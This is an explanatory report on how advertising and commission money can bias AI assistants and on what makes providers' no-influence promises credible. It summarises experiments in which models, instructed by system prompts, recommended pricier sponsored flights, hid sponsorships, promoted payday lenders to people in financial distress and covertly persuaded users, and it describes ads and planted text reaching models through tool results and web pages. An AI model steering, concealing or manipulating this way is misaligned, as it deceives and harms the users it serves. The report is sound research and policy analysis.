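# Commitments that could keep advertising- and commission-funded AI assistants acting for their users

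## How advertisers and sellers fund AI assistants, and when a promise about it is credible

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, that responds to requests in ordinary language by answering questions and carrying out tasks. The company that runs the assistant, called the provider, pays for the computing behind every answer, but most users pay it nothing. Several providers therefore sell advertising next to the answers, and sellers can also pay a provider for sending them a customer. Providers that take such money usually promise that it does not change what the assistant recommends, but users have few ways to check this.

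The conflict is older than AI assistants. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, wrote in an early paper that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". Simon cites this remark in *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* and notes that Google now earns most of its revenue from ads.

### One shopping question and the money around it

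Suppose a user asks an assistant which espresso machine to buy for under $300. The user may already have paid the provider for a subscription, and advertisers pay to appear beside questions like this one. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* explains that advertisers on ChatGPT write "context hints", short descriptions of the conversations where their product might be relevant. If the user has ad personalisation on, the ad system can also use signals from earlier chats.

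The assistant then searches and reads web pages, including reviews whose publishers earn money from the shops they link to. It may also call outside tools. Sellers and advertisers can pay these publishers and tool operators without going through the assistant's provider. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures advertisements that tool operators place in the results a model reads through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. In that case the advertiser pays the tool's operator, and the provider may not know.

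Next the model narrows the field to a few machines. A seller could pay the provider for a place on that shortlist, or the provider could quietly prefer sellers that pay it. Models readily favour a paying seller when told to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost roughly twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. The experimenters supplied the nudge themselves, so the result is not evidence that any large provider gives its models such instructions.

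Payment could also affect what the assistant writes. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that works personalised product ads into its replies, and Simon imagines a coffee brand that tops a list of recommendations because it paid. The large providers that sell ads say they don't do this. The organic answer is the part of a response that the provider says no one has paid to influence, and a paid placement is anything an advertiser has bought in or beside the response.

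The advertisement comes last, and on ChatGPT it appears below the answer. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a separate system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and looks up ads close to them, while a language model reads the chat and suggests other candidates. An auction, which OpenAI describes as relevance-weighted and second-price, then picks the winner. In an invented example of the textbook form, a department store bids $5 a click and has a relevance score of 0.4, while a coffee specialist bids $3 and has a score of 0.8. Bid times relevance is 2.0 for the store and 2.4 for the specialist, so the specialist wins despite its lower bid. It pays only what it needed to match the store's 2.0, which is 2.0 divided by 0.8, or $2.50 a click.

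If the user clicks an ad, the seller may take over the conversation. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes as business-sponsored agents that the user can talk to after the click. If the user buys, the seller may owe the provider a share of the sale. The table shows the main forms of payment, using a $250 machine as an example. All the amounts are invented.

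| Payment | What triggers it | Who pays | Provider's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per view (CPM, cost per thousand views) | The ad appears | Advertiser | 2.5 cents, at $25 per thousand |
| Per click (CPC) | The user clicks the ad | Advertiser | $3 |
| Affiliate commission | A user whom the provider referred buys | Seller | $10, at 4% |
| Checkout fee | The user completes the purchase inside the assistant | Seller | $5, at 2% |
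| Subscription | A month passes | User | $20, whatever the user buys |

OpenAI first sold ChatGPT ads only by the view, then added payment by the click in May 2026 (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). By the end of August, most campaigns used bidding per click or for outcomes such as a purchase (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). These methods overlap because an advertiser can ask the system to look for likely buyers and still pay by the click. OpenAI advises advertisers who pay by the click to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. Rijo's *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (2026) reports one account that paid $1.72 a click, and estimates that a click would have to cost about $0.26 to return as much per dollar as a Google search ad. Advertisers in that position will want lower prices or more sales per click, and a provider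 with revenue targets would presumably prefer to increase sales.

### Which assistants carry ads in late 2026

ChatGPT has the best-documented advertising business among the assistants. OpenAI first tested ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. It also puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week. Only adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see ads. Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* help page.

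Google shows ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. It introduced ads to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and had expanded them to eleven more countries by that December. In a count from the 2026 holiday season, the ads appeared mostly in apparel and electronics (Southern, 2026, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*). Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google had so far kept ads out of its separate Gemini app. Microsoft places ads below Copilot's answers and chooses them based on the whole conversation. An "ad voice" introduces each ad and explains its connection to the chat, according to a survey of official positions in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Meta uses what people say to its AI features to choose the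 ads they see across its apps. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried advertising and backed away from it. Anthropic has presented the absence of ads in its assistant Claude as a selling point.

Estimates of how often users see ads depend heavily on who is counting and what they count. The most careful work is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, an August 2026 paper by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. Three of its authors, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), also presented the research for general readers at the Brookings Institution in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*. In what is called a sock puppet audit, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts to represent people of different incomes and ethnic groups, and used them to put 335 prompts to ChatGPT. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* gives the totals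 as 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers in more than 127,000 conversations. That is a little under three ads per hundred conversations, though this is a crude average over very different prompts.

Companies that sell marketing tools have published much higher figures. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* used more than 401,000 prompts in 12 product categories between 21 May and 8 June. Deda's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (2026) used 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States. Search Engine Land notes that about one in seven of the ads in Deda's sample had essentially nothing to do with the prompt. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026) reported that by September, ads appeared in 47% of American desktop users' conversations about video games. Some of the variation probably reflects growth over the year, but more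 of it very likely comes from the choice of prompts, since a question about which laptop to buy is much more likely to draw ads than one about Roman history.

The audit also found that the odds of receiving an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income attached to an account. Compounded over a $50,000 gap, that leaves the richer account with roughly 36% of the poorer one's odds. The researchers do not attribute this to deliberate targeting, and they found no significant relationship with race. Among real users, paid plans widen the gap further because people who can afford them see no ads, which leaves those who can't afford them to depend on the provider's promise.

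### What makes a promise credible

A provider that keeps its promise about advertising still loses something if users don't believe it. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a provider that chooses the quality, the amount of advertising and the price of each of its plans. In their model, advertising lowers the value of an answer in two ways. Sponsorship may steer the advice, and users who merely suspect steering, or worry about their privacy, rely on the assistant less and tell it less. They cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. But in the same model, advertising can also pay for useful service to people who would get none if subscriptions were the only income, and a moderate limit on ads can leave consumers better off than a complete ban. Both providers and users can therefore gain from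 a promise that users can rely on.

Words alone rarely make a promise credible. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by Thomas Schelling, describes a kidnapper who would like to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will talk. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but both know that the prisoner would have every reason to break that promise once free. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to an act that would invite blackmail, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that the kidnapper could punish a betrayal. For the same reason, Schelling counted the right to be sued among a company's privileges, since no one would lend to a firm they could not sue.

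Oliver Williamson applied the idea to ordinary commerce in a 1983 article, *Credible Commitments: Using Hostages to Support Exchange*. A supplier hesitates to build a plant that serves only one buyer, because the buyer may later cancel. The buyer can reassure the supplier by handing over a "hostage", such as a bond that the buyer forfeits if it cancels. A good hostage is worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder, who would otherwise be tempted to find an excuse to keep it.

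OpenAI's history with advertising shows how little a company's statement guarantees when the company forfeits nothing by going back on it. Deda quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling a Harvard audience in May 2024 that ads were a "last resort". That remark did not bind OpenAI, which announced ads in January 2026. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concludes that consumers have little reason to believe the company's current promise about answers, and applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's ad-free status. This goes a little far, because publicly changing strategy is different from secretly breaking a promise, but neither company's words add much assurance by themselves.

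A credible commitment, then, is a promise that others can believe because they would notice a breach, and because the breach would cost the promiser more than it gained. As an inequality, the promise holds when

G < p × L

where G is the provider's gain from a year of breaking it, p is the chance that outsiders detect the breach in that year, and L is what the provider loses if they do.

In an invented example, a provider could earn an extra $50 million a year by tilting its recommendations towards advertisers, but would lose $1 billion in departing users, fines and cancelled contracts if this came out. If the chance of detection is 2%, the expected loss is $20 million, which is less than the gain, so a promise not to tilt recommendations is not credible. At 20% the expected loss is $200 million and the promise is credible. The break-even chance is the gain divided by the loss, here 5%. Counting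 later years gives the same result. At 2% a year the provider can expect about fifty years of undetected gains, worth $2.5 billion, before it loses the $1 billion, whereas at 20% it can expect five years and $250 million. Delayed punishment makes the promise harder to sustain. If the loss arrives five years after detection and the provider discounts the future at 10% a year, the $1 billion counts as only about $620 million and the break-even chance rises to 8%.

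All three quantities change over time. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) gives OpenAI's goals for advertising revenue as $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Suppose that tilting the answers would add 2% to that revenue, another invented figure. The temptation would then be $50 million at the 2026 goal and $2 billion at the 2030 goal. If the loss stayed at $1 billion, the promise would fail in 2030 even if detection were certain. The loss would have to grow forty-fold, to $40 billion, to keep the break-even chance of detection at 5%.

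The size of L depends on whether users would leave. Forrester expects only 6% of them to move to a paid plan because of ads, and expects heavy users to stay out of habit. If users reacted as little to discovering a breach, most of the loss would have to come from courts, regulators or contracts. The inequality also assumes that a company acts as a single rational decision-maker. But a manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue may have left before any loss arrives, and answers can come to favour advertisers without anyone having decided that they should. A company may therefore break a promise that passes the test, though a promise that fails it deserves little trust.

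### Why p is low for an assistant

A search engine returns a list of links, so a shop that falls from second place to ninth can see the drop, repeat the search and complain with a screenshot. An assistant composes one answer out of many sources. It may name three espresso machines and leave out forty others, whose makers have no rank to point to. Users are also poor at spotting ads inside chatbot answers. *Ads for Agents* cites research in which they often failed to do so even when the answer carried a disclosure.

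The answer also varies when the same question is repeated, so two users who are recommended different machines can't tell from the difference whether payment played a part. If payment raised a brand's appearances from 40 answers in a hundred to 45 (invented numbers again), no single answer would look wrong.

Paid influence is the difference between the answers users get and those they would get if no one had paid. Nobody outside the company sees both, because users receive only the first kind. Search engines pose the same problem, but their lists are stable enough for outsiders to track over time. Lurie and colleagues could count ChatGPT's ads in their audit because the ads were visibly separate from the text, but such a count cannot show whether the text above the ads would have been different without them.

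OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics". This doesn't show that the ads left its answers unchanged, because such metrics measure whether users believe the promise and would look the same if ads had changed the answers without anyone noticing.

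## The routes by which payment can change an answer

Before a provider can promise that payment will not change its answers, it needs a list of the ways in which payment could. If the promise covers only some of them, the provider can keep it to the letter while advertisers still shape what users read. Qiu and Mei offer such a list in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*. They define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

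influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product the assistant might recommend, u is the user's preferences, and c is the situation, including the question and the conversation so far. π is whatever someone has done to the system for commercial reasons, and ∅ means that nobody has done anything. The "do" marks a comparison between two versions of the same system, with the user and the question held fixed. In the earlier example, payment raised the brand's share of answers from 40% to 45%, so the influence is 0.05.

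Besides paid influence, Qiu and Mei count platforms that favour their own products, and outsiders who plant text on web pages to steer a model without paying its provider. They suggest disclosure for paid advertising, competition law for self-preference and better security against planted text. A provider that promises only to keep advertisers out of its answers could still favour its own products.

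Answers aren't necessarily neutral without payment either. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models about skincare products and found that, when the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time, although nobody had paid for this. An answer can therefore be poor advice without any paid influence, and a small new brand that never appears has not necessarily lost its place to an advertiser.

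### Four levels of influence

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence by what the payment changes. In the simplest case, a product mention, the assistant names a sponsor's product, such as an espresso machine, that it would otherwise have left out. When the user has asked for code, the product might be a software library, which can commit the user to paying for a service for as long as the program runs. Outsiders can at least search answers for the product's name.

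Payment can also change the framing of an answer without adding any product to it. For example, the leading treadmill maker might pay for an assistant to recommend buying a good treadmill when users ask how to get fit. The maker benefits even if the assistant compares treadmills as fairly as before. Suppose the assistant recommends home equipment in 30% of its answers about fitness and mentions the maker's treadmill in half of those, or 15% of all its fitness answers. If payment raises the share that recommend home equipment to 50%, the maker's treadmill appears in 25%. These answers contain no advertisement that the provider could label.

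Redirection changes the next step that an assistant or user takes. An assistant that books travel might search Expedia but never Booking.com, so any offer listed only on Booking.com is left out of the comparison. Suggested follow-up questions work in a similar way. Perplexity sold sponsored ones for a time, and Qiu and Mei cite them as one of the few examples that a company has shown to users.

The last level is shaping long-term preferences. Many assistants keep notes about a user from one session to the next, and a note that this user likes a certain coffee brand could tilt every later answer without the brand paying again. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence of anyone doing this for money. They rely on experiments in related fields, such as studies in which biased models shifted people's political opinions, so the danger is plausible but has hardly been measured.

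Payment can affect one answer at several levels at once, and usually only the product mention is easy to spot. Product mentions are also the easiest to sell, because an advertiser can pay per view or per click. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that auctioned places inside generated text.

### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, ran the sponsored-flight experiment described earlier as part of a larger set of tests. They used a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user writes anything) to make the model a travel assistant on a booking website and ask it to favour three sponsoring airlines. They drew these airlines at random for each trial so that a model's opinion of a particular airline would not distort the result.

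A user then asked to fly from New York to Mumbai that day. The model could choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $699 on a similar schedule. The prompt also included a clue to the user's income, such as a job as a neurosurgeon or warehouse worker. The team tested 23 models from seven families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, income group and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem before replying).

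Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The flight choice was one of seven conflicts between user and company that Wu and colleagues identified. They tested the others by having the user ask for a particular airline, a solution to a mathematics problem or help with money.

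| Conflict | What the model does for the sponsor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar products, and the sponsored one costs more | Recommends the dearer one | More than half the time in 18 of 23 models |
| The user asks to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor | Brings up the sponsor's alternative | All models did so at times: GPT-5.1 in 88% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast in 100% |
| The model describes both products | Lies about the sponsor's product or flatters it | No false facts found; Grok 4.1 Fast gave the sponsor the warmer description in about 95% of cases |
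| The user might hesitate on learning of the sponsorship | Leaves the sponsorship out | 65% on average |
| The sponsored product has a flaw, here its price | Leaves the flaw out | 21% on average |
| The model can do the task itself | Recommends a sponsored service as well | GPT-5.1 in 0% of answers, Grok 4.1 Fast in 47% |
| The sponsored service is likely to harm the user | Recommends it | More than 60% in nine of ten models |

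The rates for descriptions, sponsorship and price cover only replies in which the model mentioned the sponsored flight. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsored flights less often than most models, but when it mentioned one, it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 89% of the time. A provider that tests only which product its model recommends could therefore miss a failure to disclose sponsorship.

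In the test of harmful services, users described money trouble, such as rent due in a few days or a younger brother who needed insulin. The system prompt named two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, and instructed the model to promote them when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". The model could therefore follow the prompt without promoting either lender. GPT-5.1 still recommended them in 71% of trials, and GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3 Next did so in 100% of trials in some settings. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did (0% to 1%), so a model can receive such an instruction without acting on it.

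These rates show what models do when told to favour sponsors, not how deployed assistants behave. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* argues that the models were simply following instructions, which is normally a good thing. This is partly right, but the prompts were only suggestions, and the models differed widely in how far they went along. The result is still useful to critics of a provider's promise because one sentence in a system prompt was enough to steer the models, without retraining or changes to the ranking software, and users can't normally read that prompt. The newest of the 23 models date from late 2025, so the rates may be different for current models.

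### Income, commission and instructions to put the customer first

The models favoured the sponsor more often when the user seemed well off, in 64.1% of trials against 48.6% for users who seemed poor. To find out what drove this, Wu and colleagues gave the models explicit figures for the user's wealth and the website's commission, and fitted an equation to their choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β(c₂ − c₁)/w + γ·r·c₁

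In this equation, c₁ is the price of the sponsored flight, c₂ the price of the other one, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The constant α measures how much the model favours the sponsor regardless of wealth or commission. A positive β means that the model is less likely to recommend the sponsored flight when the extra cost is large relative to the user's wealth, and a positive γ means that it is more likely to do so when the website earns more. Most models were sensitive to the user's wealth, but their response to the commission was much less consistent.

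Maier and colleagues repeated these experiments for *Just Ask for a Table* and found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they raised the commission from 1% to 20%, the sponsored rate changed by only a few percentage points. When they raised the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000, the sponsored rate rose from 10–15% to around 90%. A provider that gave its model such an instruction could not rely on a low commission to limit the steering, which would depend heavily on the information the model had about the user.

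Wu and colleagues also added a sentence telling the model to act only in the customer's best interests. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. When Maier and colleagues added a similar sentence for GPT-4o, its rate of recommending sponsored options fell from 45% to 26%. Telling a model to put users first is therefore a weak remedy if the prompt still tells it to favour sponsors.

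### Whether users can undo the steering themselves

Maier and colleagues ran the replication on ten models whose weights anyone can download, plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. On average, the ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the two OpenAI models in 53.0%, so the basic effect appeared again in a mostly different set of models.

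They then added a request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and pick the cheapest acceptable one. The sponsored rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI models. Telling the model to disregard any instruction about sponsors worked nearly as well, with a rate of 3.7% for the open models. Asking it to act as an independent travel adviser left the rate at 20.1%, apparently because some models treated the role as play-acting and kept following the system prompt.

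The remedy suits this experiment unusually well because the two flights differed mainly in price and the request told the model to decide by price. Someone choosing an espresso machine also cares about the coffee, the noise and how long the machine will last, and a sponsor's machine can look good on any of these. The request also worked because the model could already see both flights, since a table can't restore an option that someone removed before the model saw the list.

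The models also promoted harmful products. The ten open models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. *Just Ask for a Table* did not test the table request on these loans. It argues that people in financial distress are in no position to compare offers, so the model's safety training is their only protection. The researchers counted promotions by searching replies for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would count as a promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and put this error below 2%, but that sample is too small to support such a low figure. The promotion rate would still be very high if the error were several times larger.

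Other rates depend more on which judge scores the replies. Both teams used a language model, GPT-4o. When Maier and colleagues had other judges score the same 1,000 replies, the sponsored rate rose from 47% with GPT-4o to 65% with one judge and 71% with another. The share of replies that hid a sponsorship was 33% with GPT-4o but 5% with an open model. The drop after the table request barely changed between judges, so it is more reliable than any single concealment rate.

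### Influence that arrives before the answer

Payment can change a recommendation even if the part of the system that makes it has no information about who paid. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, demonstrated this with clarifying questions. In one example, a shopper is choosing between two headphones. Headphone A is much better on one feature and headphone B on comfort, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about A's strong feature will still truthfully answer "comfort", because the question left that feature out. The recommending part of the system then uses this answer to pick B.

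Li compared three versions of the question-asking assistant across 40 simulated cases. With a neutral instruction, the final recommendation was the sponsored product 40% of the time. The rate was the same with a mild commercial instruction, in which Li told the assistant that the platform would benefit from a certain product but that it should stay helpful. The rate rose to 70% when Li explicitly told the assistant to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's. The resulting questions left the simulated shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

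The shoppers were computer programs with invented preferences, and all the cases came from one simple template, so the numbers don't carry over to real customers. The mild instruction had no detectable effect, which counts against the idea that any hint of a commercial motive corrupts a model's questions. But the experiment shows that a provider could truthfully promise to keep sponsors away from its ranking system and still steer the result. An AI judge reviewed 20 of the steered recommendations and found all of them consistent with what the shopper had said.

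Advertisers can also reach the model through the material it reads and the tools it calls. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment in which manipulated web pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. For *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef and colleagues searched in November 2026 for advertising on public MCP servers, the programs through which assistants call outside tools. Of 101,363 servers that responded without a login, 579 (0.57%) showed signs of advertising, and 226 returned ads when the researchers called their tools. This share is small, but the researchers couldn't inspect servers that require a login, and they had already found 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents.

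More than half of the traceable ads came from affiliate links. The tool's operator may earn a commission on a product that the tool would have listed anyway, so the link alone doesn't prove that anyone changed the results. Ads that operators inserted as extra items were rarer, with 197 on nine servers, but they can change the options the model chooses from.

Only 9.3% of the ads carried an explicit "sponsored" label. Even a labelled ad reaches the model as ordinary text, and the model may drop the label from its answer. *Ads for Agents* cites experiments in which AI agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored", which gives operators a reason to leave the label out. It also describes a 2026 study by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, who found that this penalty weakens when the system prompt names a booking platform as the party the agent works for. The same tool result can therefore lead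 to different advice depending on the role a company assigns the model, even if the prompt mentions no particular advertiser.

### What users notice

In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang and colleagues tested their chatbot, which works ads into its replies, with 179 people. Of the participants whose chatbot disclosed its advertising, 49.15% noticed no ads. The true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, because the participants were divided between several versions of the chatbot. Many people noticed the product mentions but didn't think of them as advertising. Without a disclosure, participants rated replies that contained ads as more credible and more helpful than ordinary replies. With a disclosure, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, which gives a provider a reason not to disclose its ads.

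A larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), measured what people chose. Its 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, each picked a title from a real Kindle catalogue to receive afterwards. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of participants would have picked one by chance. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. One version of the chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and three others were instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

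| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, better placement only | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, better placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero, and they accounted for most of the failures. In the version with open persuasion, only 22.3% of participants reported any steering, but those who did usually identified the right books.

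Better placement alone had little effect, and the difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot was not statistically significant. The effect came mainly from what the chatbot wrote about the books. A promise that payment won't affect the order of recommendations would therefore not cover the strongest form of influence in this experiment. The labels and the warning reduced the sponsored share by only 5.7 points, a change that was also not significant.

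Hiding the persuasion cut its effect from about 41 percentage points above the 20% expected by chance to about 21, and lowered the detection score by almost the same proportion. If p in the inequality G < p × L depended only on users' own detection, a provider that steered more subtly would gain about half as much at about half the risk, so its promise would be no more credible than before.

As in the flight study, the models were following the researchers' instructions, and choosing a free book is a low-stakes decision. The results also don't show that people ended up with bad books, because the researchers assigned sponsorship at random and the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 for their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. People who had used a chatbot also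 rated the experience more highly than people who had used the search page, so a provider that tracked only sales and satisfaction would not have noticed a problem.

The researchers then told participants which books had been sponsored and repeated the $1 offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in each of the three versions with persuasion, including the one that had carried labels all along. It fell by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page, which could have been due to chance.

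## Writing a commerce policy that can be tested

A commerce policy is a provider's published rules on how advertising, commissions and partnerships may affect its product. Outsiders can check some of these rules easily. Microsoft says that ads in Copilot appear below the answer, so one screenshot of an ad inside an answer would prove it wrong. Other rules are almost impossible to disprove. OpenAI promises in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (16 January 2026) that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you", but outsiders cannot observe what a company optimises for.

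To test a rule, an outsider needs to know what it covers and what would count as breaking it. The rule's value as a commitment also depends on who could see a breach and what the provider would then lose.

### What the providers promise

The January page also contains OpenAI's central promise, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." The company has since added detail on its help page about ads. For the other providers, the table uses the official statements that Qiu and Mei collected up to May 2026 for *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

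| Provider and date | Promise | What it leaves open | Who could see a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, advertising principles, January 2026 | Ads do not influence answers | What counts as an ad, an answer or influence | Mostly staff |
| OpenAI, help page on ads, late 2026 | Ads run on separate systems; the chat model can't see them by default; clicks on ads stay out of memory | Whether OpenAI trains models on ad clicks | Mostly staff |
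| Microsoft, Copilot, May 2026 | Ads appear below the answer, with an introduction explaining their connection to the chat | What the answer itself contains | Any user |
| Google, AI Overviews, May 2026 | Ads can appear above, below and in some countries within the overview | Whether ads affect the overview's text | Any user, for placement |
| Perplexity, product listings, May 2026 | An algorithm ranks products; advertisers can't pay to appear among related products | The written answer, and payments other than advertising | Mostly staff |
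| Anthropic, Claude, May 2026 | No sponsored links beside chats, no influence from advertisers, no unsolicited placements of other companies' products | Anthropic's own products, and payments from companies that don't advertise | Any user, for links |

The Microsoft and Google statements mainly concern where ads appear, so either company could follow them exactly and still let advertisers affect the text. Qiu and Mei left the Gemini app out of their comparison because they found no official documentation of paid advertising in it. The absence of ads gives users some protection today, but Google could add them to Gemini without breaking any promise recorded in the comparison. Meta's official pages disclosed no paid placement inside Meta AI's replies, but that is weaker than promising there will be none.

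Anthropic's promise is the easiest to check in one respect, because a single sponsored link beside a conversation would break it. It also removes the advertising income that would tempt the company to bias its answers. But the part about influence on responses is as hard to test as OpenAI's. The word "unsolicited" also limits the promise, because a user who asks Claude which espresso machine to buy has solicited a product recommendation and has to rely on the vaguer promise about influence.

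OpenAI's help page covers more of the ways payment can change an answer, with an exception. A user can choose "Ask ChatGPT" on an ad, which shows the ad to the model. If the user lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, that conversation can then affect later answers. This is reasonable because the user started the conversation, but it makes the January sentence, taken literally, untrue.

### What OpenAI changed in its ad and shopping rules

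OpenAI's rules on where ads may appear are much more detailed than its promise about answers. In January it said it would keep ads away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), the company stopped automatically excluding ads from conversations about medical, legal and financial advice in April. The 20 November version still bars ads from conversations that are about a sensitive health condition of the user or someone close to them, or that reveal serious financial hardship. The protection is narrower than in January, but a tester can now describe such a situation to ChatGPT and see whether an ad appears.

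The same changelog records that in September OpenAI clarified its right to refuse ads that conflict with its "business interests, or competitive position". A rival assistant may therefore be unable to advertise on ChatGPT. In February OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first during the test, but it now says on its help page that it also considers advertisers' bids when ordering ads.

OpenAI has changed its shopping rules without publishing a changelog. On 31 October 2026, its *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* page stated that ChatGPT selected product results "independently" and that they were not "influenced by any OpenAI partnerships". PPC Land's *How ChatGPT product results are selected, displayed and ranked* quotes an earlier version that also used the word "independently". By 5 December, OpenAI had removed both phrases and said only that product results "are not ads" and that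 it described the selection further down the page.

The October wording was hard to reconcile with the rest of the page, where OpenAI said that its integration with the catalogue of Shopify, a company that runs online shops for merchants, helped products appear "more accurately and completely". Such an integration can affect which products users see even if no merchant pays for a better position. The new wording may be more accurate, but it commits OpenAI to less, because a provider can favour a partner's products without selling ads for them.

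### Ranking the shops that pay a fee

OpenAI's checkout policy shows that a promise about product results may not cover how an assistant ranks merchants. Instant Checkout, introduced in September 2025, let people buy a product without leaving ChatGPT, and merchants paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said that the fee did not influence product results and that Instant Checkout items were "not preferred". The next sentence listed "whether Instant Checkout is enabled" among the factors for ranking merchants that sell the same product.

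Both statements can be true. Suppose ten shops sell the same espresso machine. Paying OpenAI a fee does not help the machine get onto ChatGPT's shortlist, but once the user picks it, a shop that pays the fee may rank above one that doesn't. OpenAI said the reason was the user's experience, and an easier checkout does help the user. It also brought OpenAI income, and a user looking at the list of shops could not tell whether convenience or income had affected the ranking.

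OpenAI stepped back from Instant Checkout six months later. According to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), the first version had not been flexible enough, so merchants would use their own checkouts instead. OpenAI's current shopping page lists the ranking factors for merchants as availability, price, quality and whether a shop is the maker or main seller of the product. It no longer lists checkout. But OpenAI introduces the list with "factors like", so a tester who found another factor would not have shown that the company broke its policy.

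The issue may arise again with the payment service described in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). OpenAI released the service in November, initially for Pro subscribers in the United States. It lets AI agents pay for purchases, but only on websites that don't block them, so an agent has a practical reason to prefer shops where it can pay. A written rule would need to distinguish that reason from any benefit to OpenAI.

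### Commercial aims in the Model Spec

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. The version of 27 October 2025 forbids them to pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers" (OpenAI, 2025). In its example, a user on the free plan is considering an upgrade but is short of money and needs only coding hints and help with emails. A good reply compares the plans and explains that the free one may be enough, whereas telling the user they "should definitely upgrade" breaks the rule. Anyone can put this question to ChatGPT and judge the reply.

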